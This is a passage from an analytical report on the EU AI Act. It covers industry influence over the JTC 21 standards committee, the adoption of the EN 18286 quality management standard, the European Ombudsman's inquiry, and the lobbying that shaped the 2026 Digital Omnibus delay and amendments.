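| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
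| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list of JTC 21 members. Campaigners quote this figure, but it depends on who advertises their membership. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains customers by mentioning JTC 21 online, whereas a civil servant or a trade union expert gains little. Some companies may also prefer that their employees keep quiet. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim of membership. The consultants' commercial interest is also a reason to assume a bias between individuals, although the organisation wrote that there was "no reason to assume a bias".

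Members the search missed could change the result. The Commission told the campaign group that more than 200 experts had registered. If exactly 200 had registered and all 143 people it found were members, the search missed 57. Business and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 came from either, and 68% if all of them did. The 55% figure is a reasonable guess within a wide range.

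More than half of the 54 corporate representatives in the count worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American ones, which is roughly as many as civil society had. The search found four current employees each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. At least two experts worked for DigitalEurope, so trade associations take part directly as well as through their members. The evidence for "Big Tech" dominance comes from the interviews rather than the count. Interviewees described the companies' experience, their presence in several delegations and the time their employees could spend on the work. One expert recalled meetings in which nobody else represented a European interest.

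At first, the European Commission agreed in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and said that far more civil society experts were taking part than in other work on product safety.

Thirteen months later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on their internal platform, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

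The membership may have changed between the two statements, or the two sides may have classified consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independents, corporations would make up 38% of it and everyone else 62%, so the same list of people could support both claims. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know who pays the consultants, which neither count covers.

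In the reply they annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC did not dispute the 55% figure. They explained their confidentiality rules and pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had gone beyond their usual practice by running a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, had published an overview of the committee's projects in autumn 2024 and called it "highly unusual" for a committee to release such information.

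Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission said that the national standards body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Hosting brings a company goodwill and contacts, but it is weak evidence that the company influenced a standard.

### What the experts argued about

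A basic disagreement was whether to adopt international standards or write European ones. CEN and CENELEC cooperate with the international bodies ISO and IEC and often adopt their texts unchanged. A December 2023 report puts the share of direct adoptions at 35% for CEN and 81% for CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and IEC give priority to international work, provided it meets European legal and market requirements.

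Companies that sell in many countries prefer to follow one standard everywhere. Hallensleben said that global players want European standards to be as close to international ones as possible. This saves them money. The Commission also wants internationally compatible standards. A small firm that sells only in Europe gains less from that compatibility.

Relying on international texts also gives their writers an advantage. A Huawei vice-president chairs SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and company employees lead many of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven international standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of those editors represented corporations. Consumer and labour organisations with a place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42. Dornier said that even with that right, they would need twice the resources.

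Neither side has won this argument completely. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. The Commission accepts that some international standards suit the Act, partly because European experts helped to write them. It has rejected at least one other.

The experts also disagreed about how binding a standard should be. ISO and IEC standards may contain requirements, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, or recommendations, which it may ignore. Only requirements help create the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying by technology companies had often limited the international texts to recommendations. Hallensleben said more generally that many stakeholders prefer best practice to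 enforceable requirements.

A binding requirement can govern either the work a company does or the result it achieves. For a recruitment tool, a process standard might require the provider to look for gaps in the training data, compare results for men and women, correct any problems and keep records. A result standard might limit the difference between the error rates for the two groups. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could follow every step of a process standard and still sell a harmful system. Hallensleben agreed that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

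Companies have an interest in process standards, because a firm that has done the prescribed work can prove compliance even if its product performs badly. But caution about numerical limits is also reasonable, because an acceptable error rate for a tool that sorts CVs may be far too high for one that helps to diagnose cancer. Choosing a limit also means deciding how much unfairness the law should tolerate, and a technical committee has little democratic authority to decide that.

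The Commission tends to favour results that an outsider can verify. Under its checklist for assessing standards, tests should be reproducible and wording should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all of JTC 21's drafts against this list and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The Commission has not published the detailed results, so it is unclear which drafts were too vague or who had wanted them that way.

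The sharpest disagreement was about the meaning of "risk". The Commission explained that ISO uses the word to mean risk to an organisation. The AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool gives older applicants lower scores than equally qualified younger ones, a manager who considers risk to the company will weigh the likelihood of a lawsuit against the revenue the tool brings in, and may decide to keep selling it. Under the Act, the provider has to consider the harm to the applicants, even if they never find out about it. The expert who sat on both committees said that ISO's definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

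The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. Companies may therefore have brought it to Europe out of habit, since earlier international AI standards already used it. The Commission has consistently insisted on the Act's meaning.

### The quality management standard

These disagreements came to focus on Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the written procedures, responsibilities and checks a company uses to control how it develops and maintains a product. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and JTC 21 had to decide whether to adopt it or write its own. It drafted its own, prEN 18286, which became EN 18286 when it was finished.

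| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | SC 42, at world level | JTC 21, at European level |
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | How a provider meets Article 17 |
| Central idea | Risk to the organisation | Quality, which means compliance with the AI Act |
| Published | December 2023 | July 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity under the Act | No | Yes, since October 2026 |

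The expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that already followed it would have had little more to do in Europe. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. Hallensleben explained that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. In May 2024 the AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the final Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between the two management systems in their concept of risk and their purpose, and had ruled the international standard unsuitable.

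The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lost, even though one of them had supplied the editor. The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard mattered more than the number of company employees on the committee, because a standard without a citation would not have given the companies the legal benefit they wanted.

They still got part of what they wanted. The expert who sat on both committees said that JTC 21 went through the international standard line by line and followed it where possible. Smith writes that the draft contains notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 and an annex that maps one standard to the other. These companies can reuse part of their earlier work, which makes compliance cheaper without necessarily weakening it.

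Groups outside big business played a substantial part in developing EN 18286. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafted it. StandICT.eu, through which the EU funds experts who need support, lists one of its fellows as a convenor (*Artificial Intelligence*). The consumer organisation ANEC said its experts had contributed from the beginning and expected the standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

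EN 18286 is weak evidence of how JTC 21 will treat measurable results, because Article 17 requires procedures, and even a strict standard for them mostly describes how a company should work. The harder decisions concern accuracy, bias and acceptable risk.

The evidence about who wanted ISO/IEC 42001 is also thin. It comes mainly from one anonymous expert, and no company letter or minutes are known. It does not reach even level 1 (a dated demand) on the four-level scale. The rejection of the standard is well documented, because the Commission has explained it in writing twice.

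### Common specifications, funding and open lists

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, have both taken part in AI standards work, and they want the Commission to take over the most political part of it. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal for two separate tracks. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would lead an open process and issue common specifications where a product affects many groups with conflicting interests or the rules are politically controversial. Yeung pointed out that the AI Act already lets the Commission do this, and that JTC 21 was about to miss an August deadline.

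Their argument is strongest for fundamental rights. Engineers from competing firms can usually agree on the shape of a plug because they all benefit from a common one. Job applicants and the company that scores them have no such shared interest, and applicants rarely help write the standards. A Commission official who sets an acceptable level of discrimination at least answers to commissioners whom the Parliament can remove.

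Common specifications would not necessarily reduce business influence. Senior Commission officials held most of their recorded meetings on AI in 2023 with companies and trade associations, so lobbyists could turn to the Commission instead. The process would be easier to observe, since the Commission has to disclose those meetings and could publish its drafts, as it did for the Code of Practice. But the Commission would need technical knowledge that many of the people in JTC 21 gained by working for AI companies.

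Yeung and Shaw's division between the tracks would also be hard to apply, because a single standard on accuracy may cover both a machine that must not injure its operator and a credit-scoring tool that must not discriminate. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that lawmakers would have to work out the criteria in more detail.

The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. Guidance would be quicker to write, but following it would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

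The EU already pays for some groups to take part in standardisation. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, while Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These sums cover work on all kinds of products, not only AI. ANEC has experts in every working group of JTC 21, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, but ECOS mostly monitors the work.

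According to the Commission's 2025 evaluation of EU standardisation, this funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said that gathering comments and attending the meetings is a full-time job. Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to JTC 21's documents. More money would help with both problems, but it would not give the four organisations a vote, which only national bodies have. Grants for consumer groups and unions to join the mirror committees might therefore achieve more than larger grants in Brussels.

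Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, to make consultants disclose their clients, and to release minutes and working documents. Even JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission said it therefore had no document it could release that named their employers.

The campaign group's account leaves out some limits on secrecy. *Bias baked in* quotes a code of conduct under which participants may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others. The full sentence, which the Commission quotes, applies only to information that is not in the official minutes and is used without prior consent. The practical effect may still be broad. One participant told the investigators that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

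The Commission objected to publication mainly to protect personal data and copyright. Copyright could justify withholding a draft, particularly as CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the finished standards, but it does not explain why a list of employers should be secret. Privacy is a better reason to withhold individual names, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish information on who sits on their AI committees.

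### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its demands to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the Commission was failing to make the work on AI standards open, balanced and accountable, and cited two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2016 case about building materials, the Court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In March 2024 it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

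The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter announcing it, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the standards bodies' content and methods. She found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings. She sent 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

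In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. It decides what to request, monitors the work and reviews the result. But it maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as a standard met the legal requirements. It added that the Court's 2024 ruling did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that early disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

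The legal distinction is reasonable, but it gives the public access mainly after the important choices have been made. The public enquiry helps somewhat, because anyone can comment on a full draft, but by then the working group has settled the structure of the text, and readers cannot see which alternatives it rejected.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. It argued that the rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expert group on AI, which had many members from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for disclosure of interests, which would not exclude anyone.

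On 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored JTC 21 and tried to include more groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies, and she asked for a meeting before mid-June.

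The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

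The campaigners were right that the process was too closed, but the Commission did not break the rules of good administration. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not whether companies had weakened a particular standard, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that they control JTC 21.

### Which standards are ready, and why the rest are late

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026 as the first standard supporting the AI Act. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later, and calls EN 18286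 the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI.

Following EN 18286 helps a provider comply with Article 17, but the standard does not specify how accurate a recruitment tool must be or how much bias is acceptable. The Commission had wanted the full set of standards in 2025. Their delay later became a main argument for postponing the high-risk duties, so it matters whether the companies that gained from the postponement had also caused the delay.

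Corporate Europe Observatory claims that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies were slowing JTC 21 on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The motive is plausible and the dispute did take place, but only five months passed between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Office's finding that it did not fit the Act. If the dispute caused a delay of more than a year, it must have begun while ISO and IEC were still drafting the standard or continued after the AI Office gave its view. Either is possible, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not give dates.

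The order in which the standards appeared is stronger evidence against this explanation. The quality management standard was ready first, but it should have been among the last if the companies' push for ISO/IEC 42001 had been the main cause of delay. The dispute may have delayed the quality management standard, but it cannot explain why the others took even longer. The argument about the definition of risk might have slowed the risk management standard, though nobody has documented by how much.

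Drafting took most of the time needed to produce EN 18286. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and JTC 21 sent a complete draft to the public enquiry 29 months later, on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the target date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The enquiry, vote, publication and citation together took less than 12 months. iTeh's later catalogue page for the standard, *Artificial Intelligence*, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months before its due date. The national votes, one of the stages at which a multinational can multiply its influence, did not delay this standard.

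The drafting was slow partly because of the law itself. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act entered into force, while the Parliament and the Council were still changing the text. That request covered the areas in the legislative proposal, as the Commission recalled when it replaced the request in 2025. The experts therefore had to draft standards for rules that could still change, and they had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no committee had done for a harmonised standard before.

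The faults that the Commission found in February 2025 are another explanation for the delay. It had reviewed every draft, and it complained mainly about the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. Companies that wanted loose requirements could have produced vague drafts, but so could a committee of more than 200 people with different employers, countries and professions, without anyone intending it. New participants from civil society may also have slowed the work, because they raised questions about rights that engineers had not previously had to answer. Such a delay would be a drawback of making the process more inclusive, but it would not justify excluding them.

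Late standards can also hurt large companies, which then have to prove compliance on their own. A multinational with a big legal department can bear this cost more easily than a start-up, and it may prefer uncertainty to a strict standard. That would give it a reason to delay the standards, but it does not show that it did.

On the available evidence, companies' preference for an international text probably delayed one standard, by an uncertain amount, while the early request and the difficulty of the subject affected all of the standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was "aware and concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the problems inside JTC 21, but it did not blame industry.

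## 2025 and 2026: the campaign for delay and the Digital Omnibus

Companies' best argument for postponing the high-risk duties was that the standards were late. The original Article 113, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set those duties to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. During 2025, trade associations, company leaders and the US government called for a pause, and the Commission proposed one that November. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun.

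### The calls for a pause

In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked the EU for "excessive" regulation, according to a SpaceDaily article that summer. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to push for a pause in implementing the Act. In June the Commission said it was open to pausing the law if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

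Some of the pressure for delay came from inside the EU. Out-Law News reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law, which would change only the starting date of rules already adopted. The EU had recently done this with its sustainability rules for companies, so officials had a model to copy.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, forums and associations, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They signed as part of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI developers. According to Silicon Canals, the pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later, as well as the high-risk duties.

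heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* commented that, until then, mainly large American companies had lobbied against the Act. That overlooks the European business leaders' letter of June 2023. One of its three initiators, the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, also speaks for the EU AI Champions Initiative on its website.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, despite the letter's more urgent demand to delay them. Mistral signed the Code of Practice within weeks of asking for a pause.

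### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, together with a second bill that would loosen the GDPR and other data laws. The second bill has moved more slowly.

The Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI bill were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* that amendments tabled in February 2026 divided MEPs along party lines. Centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial AI from the Act. Progressive groups wanted to strengthen enforcement and reverse most of what the Commission had proposed.

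The delay itself caused little disagreement between the institutions. Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that by 11 March the MEPs negotiating the Parliament's text had kept the timetable for the high-risk duties, as the Council had. Industrial products were harder to agree on. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but still disagreed about the list of product laws in Annex I. They reached a deal on 7 May, after talks the day before, and the governments' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

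The table tracks the four main demands. Its middle columns draw mostly on *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), in which the law firm Cuatrecasas traces the origin of each provision. The last column comes from the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Demand | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Positions, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
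| Later dates for high-risk duties | Duties start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards and tools are ready | Council and Parliament: fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for Annex III areas, 2 August 2028 for products |
| No registration of exempted systems | Registration duty deleted | Progressive MEPs wanted to reverse most of the proposal | Duty kept, with two items of information removed |
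| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Allowed for all systems and models where "necessary" | Council and Parliament: "strictly necessary" | Allowed for all systems and models where "strictly necessary" |
| Industrial products out of the Act | No product law moved | Parliament: move them all; Council: move machinery | Only machinery moved |

If the talks had failed, the high-risk duties would have started in August with no harmonised standards in place. This put pressure on everyone in the talks and probably helps to explain why MEPs gave up most of their demand on industrial products.

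### How much delay each group got

The page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from an independent information site, puts the postponement at 16 months for Annex III areas and 12 months for products. The groups had asked for different things. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports that Bitkom wanted a 24-month postponement of the high-risk duties. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026) includes the other associations' requests.

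| Who asked | Delay requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Two years for high-risk and general-purpose duties | 16 months, 12 months for products, none for general-purpose models |
| Bitkom | 24 months for high-risk duties | 16 months, 12 for products |
| DigitalEurope | Until at least 12 months after the relevant standards | Fixed dates, whenever the standards arrive |
| CCIA Europe | The whole Act, until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards | Fixed dates, for high-risk duties only |
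| Meta | A pause of the whole Act with no end date | Fixed dates, for high-risk duties only |

For the company leaders, the formula for preference attainment gives a clear result. If their two years run from each original date, they score:

- Annex III areas: 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.67
- regulated products: 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5
- general-purpose models: 0 ÷ 24 = 0

Meta's request has no score, because a pause without an end date gives the formula nothing to divide by.

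DigitalEurope asked for the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. The Commission proposed the same approach, with a shorter interval for Annex III systems. The obligations for these systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI in products would have started 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, the rules for recruitment tools, which are Annex III systems, would have applied from 1 September 2027. The Council and the Parliament removed the condition and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates.

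A fixed date lets companies plan, but it helps them only if the standards come in time. For EN 18286, the quality management standard that took effect in October 2026, DigitalEurope's 12 months would end seven weeks before the Annex III duties begin. Any standard the Commission cites after 2 December 2026 leaves providers of Annex III systems less than 12 months. For example, a risk management standard cited on 2 June 2027 would leave them six months.

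The fixed dates also removed an incentive to slow work on the standards. Under the Commission's version, a company with employees on the standards committee could have delayed its duties by slowing that work, at least until the latest date. Now it gains no time this way unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

The scores leave out a lasting effect of the delay. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the tool by August 2026 to qualify. Most software changes often, so many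 tools will lose the exemption, but authorities will first have to decide which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Registration of exempted systems

DOT Europe asked the Commission to drop the registration duty for providers that could justify using the high-risk exemption. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish all mandatory registration, along with the databases. The Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which would have granted DOT Europe's request.

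Both associations made their requests in the Commission's consultation before the proposal, so this is level 3 evidence on the four-level scale. It is stronger evidence of influence than the delay, because late standards are no reason to stop registering systems. But the Commission was looking for paperwork to cut in many fields at the time, and its officials could have chosen this duty without the associations' influence.

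The final law keeps the duty, which recital 22 describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to include in each entry a short summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or a list of the countries where it is available. They must still give their name, the system's purpose and the condition for exemption they rely on.

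A journalist could therefore discover that a company has exempted a CV-sorting tool, but the database would no longer include the reason. Naranjo and Day opposed the Omnibus as a whole, but their *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* calls the registration duty "largely saved".

### Sensitive data to correct bias

A developer usually needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to check whether a recruitment tool gives some ethnic groups lower scores. EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The 2024 Act made an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Google asked the Commission to extend the exception to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and ITI made almost the same request.

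The Commission proposed the extension and lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Council restored the stricter test. According to Stieffatre, the MEPs' draft of 11 March dropped the word "strict" for systems that are not high-risk. The word appears again in a recital in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), dated 19 March.

Industry therefore got the wider scope but not the looser test. A developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, control access to it, keep it from other parties, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why it needed the data.

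Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl discuss this change under the heading "Using your sensitive data to train AI". The heading is misleading, because the new article covers only finding and correcting bias. The broader permission to train models on personal data is in the second bill. The two groups make a better objection when they question the method, citing research suggesting that statistical corrections often fail and miss many forms of discrimination.

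Hacker and colleagues supported the extension. They argued that if testing an ordinary system for bias could break privacy law, some developers would not test it. They also noticed that the old exception was due to start on the same day as the high-risk duties, too late to help anyone prepare for them. The Omnibus fixes this by letting providers use the data in advance.

### Industrial products

Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, are to get matching AI requirements through their own safety laws. Manufacturers preferred Section B because they feared a second set of paperwork.

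Unlike the demands on registration and sensitive data, this one gained ground after the Commission published its proposal. The proposal did not change the machinery regulation. The Parliament voted to move every product law out of Section A, but the final law moved only the machinery regulation. Makers of medical devices stayed under the Act, although the Commission may still limit duties that product law already covers.

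Hacker and colleagues had recommended moving all the product laws out of Section A, but any sector that had not written AI requirements into its own law by 2 August 2028 would automatically return to it. The Omnibus sets the same date for machinery but has no such fallback. If the Commission missed the deadline, AI in machinery would be subject to neither the Act's high-risk requirements nor the new ones.

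Other manufacturers gained a narrower definition of "safety component", the term that decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. It no longer covers AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The definition should still cover software that decides whether a lift's doors can close safely, but no longer software that groups passengers by floor to shorten waiting times.

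### The January 2026 comparison

The best-known evidence of influence on the Omnibus is the analysis that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in January 2026. The two groups set passages from the Commission's two bills beside quotations from lobby papers. They linked seven of the eight changes they examined mainly to the positions of large technology companies and their associations. They thought insurers had been decisive for the eighth, which loosens the rules on automated decisions.

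Only three of the eight concern the AI Act: the delay, registration and sensitive data. The other five would change privacy law. The figure of seven out of eight is therefore weak evidence about AI safety duties, and it covers only the Commission's proposals. The final law kept the full delay, set a stricter test for sensitive data, and left the registration duty in place.

The quotations are good evidence of what companies asked for, and many come from replies to the Commission's consultation. But the method starts from the proposed changes and matches them to similar demands, so it misses demands that the Commission ignored. Some of the quoted demands also went well beyond the proposal. Meta had asked for an open-ended pause and DigitalEurope had asked for the whole database to be abolished, but the Commission proposed neither.

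Like the technology companies, European manufacturers, banks and at least one government favoured more time, as did Hacker and colleagues.

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations named in the comparison to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond, which is not evidence either way.

The clearest statement that outside views changed the text concerns a smaller provision, the 2024 Act's requirement that companies ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. In the Omnibus, the Commission explained its plan to drop that duty by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. This comes close to level 4 evidence because the drafters connected the change to what they had heard, but they did not name the stakeholders.

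### How much Washington mattered

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also credit the Trump administration, writing that its year-long campaign with technology companies had "clearly paid off". The timing fits, and the US government asked the Commission for a pause before the proposal, so this is also level 3 evidence.

There are good reasons to doubt that Washington's pressure was decisive. Mario Draghi had already called for simpler rules in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, before Donald Trump returned to office. The final law also left unchanged the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, although these duties most directly affect American developers such as OpenAI and Google. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen a law it had only just finished, but no published document shows how much this pressure mattered.

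### The case for simplification

Hacker and colleagues make the most detailed case for changing the Act. Their study, commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. The German AI Association, whose leaders had signed the 2023 letter, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The sample is small and the researchers chose it deliberately, so it can show what problems companies have but not how common those problems are.

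Hacker and colleagues supported a delay mostly because companies would have too little time to comply. In November 2025, they expected the harmonised standards to gain legal effect in mid-2026 at the earliest, which would have left companies a few months at most before August. The companies they interviewed estimated that complying with a single standard takes at least 12 months, and the committee was working on about 35. Without standards, companies would have to pay for expert opinions, which is hardest on small firms. Hacker and colleagues therefore called the industry's demand for 24 months justified.

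This is a strong reason for some delay, with or without lobbying, but a weaker reason for giving everyone the same delay. Hacker and colleagues themselves suggested that authorities could suspend enforcement only for small and medium-sized firms until the standards were ready. That would have dealt with the unfairness to small firms while large companies started on time.

Another of their options was to start the duties 12 months late and enforce them 12 months after that. The duties for Annex III systems would then have begun in August 2027, four months before the date lawmakers chose, but enforcement would not have begun until August 2028.

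The delay also has a drawback that company interviews are unlikely to reveal. Naranjo and Day point out that AI systems in listed areas can operate without the safeguards for longer, which leaves people exposed to errors and discrimination. They also object that the Commission proposed the changes without a proper impact assessment. Without one, it is hard to compare what companies save with what job applicants or borrowers might lose.

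Hacker and colleagues' proposals differed in part from industry's demands. They wanted to ban police from using facial recognition on recorded footage of public places, and to bring the labelling of AI-generated content forward to February 2026. They opposed a general exemption for small firms, because a discriminatory hiring tool does the same harm whatever the size of the firm that sells it. They also wanted to take credit scoring and insurance off the high-risk list, because financial law already covers many of the same issues, and to move workplace AI into a separate directive. The Omnibus adopted none of these positions.

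### What lawmakers added or put back

The largest addition to the Commission's proposal is a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into nude ones. The Council and the Parliament both included the ban in their positions in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

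The bans also cover systems that were not built to produce such material. A provider breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and is designed in a way that makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes. The developer of a general image generator could therefore be liable even if it never advertised nude pictures. The fine for breaking one of the Act's bans can be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

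The wording gives careful providers some protection. Recital 12 of the European Union regulation lists measures they might take, such as cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. The standard for these measures depends on the state of the art and on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. People who use an AI system break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

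MEPs also kept part of the duty on AI literacy, which the Commission wanted to replace with encouragement from governments. Under the final text, companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. This is weaker than the rule that had applied since February 2025, so the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* is wrong to claim that nothing already in force was rolled back.

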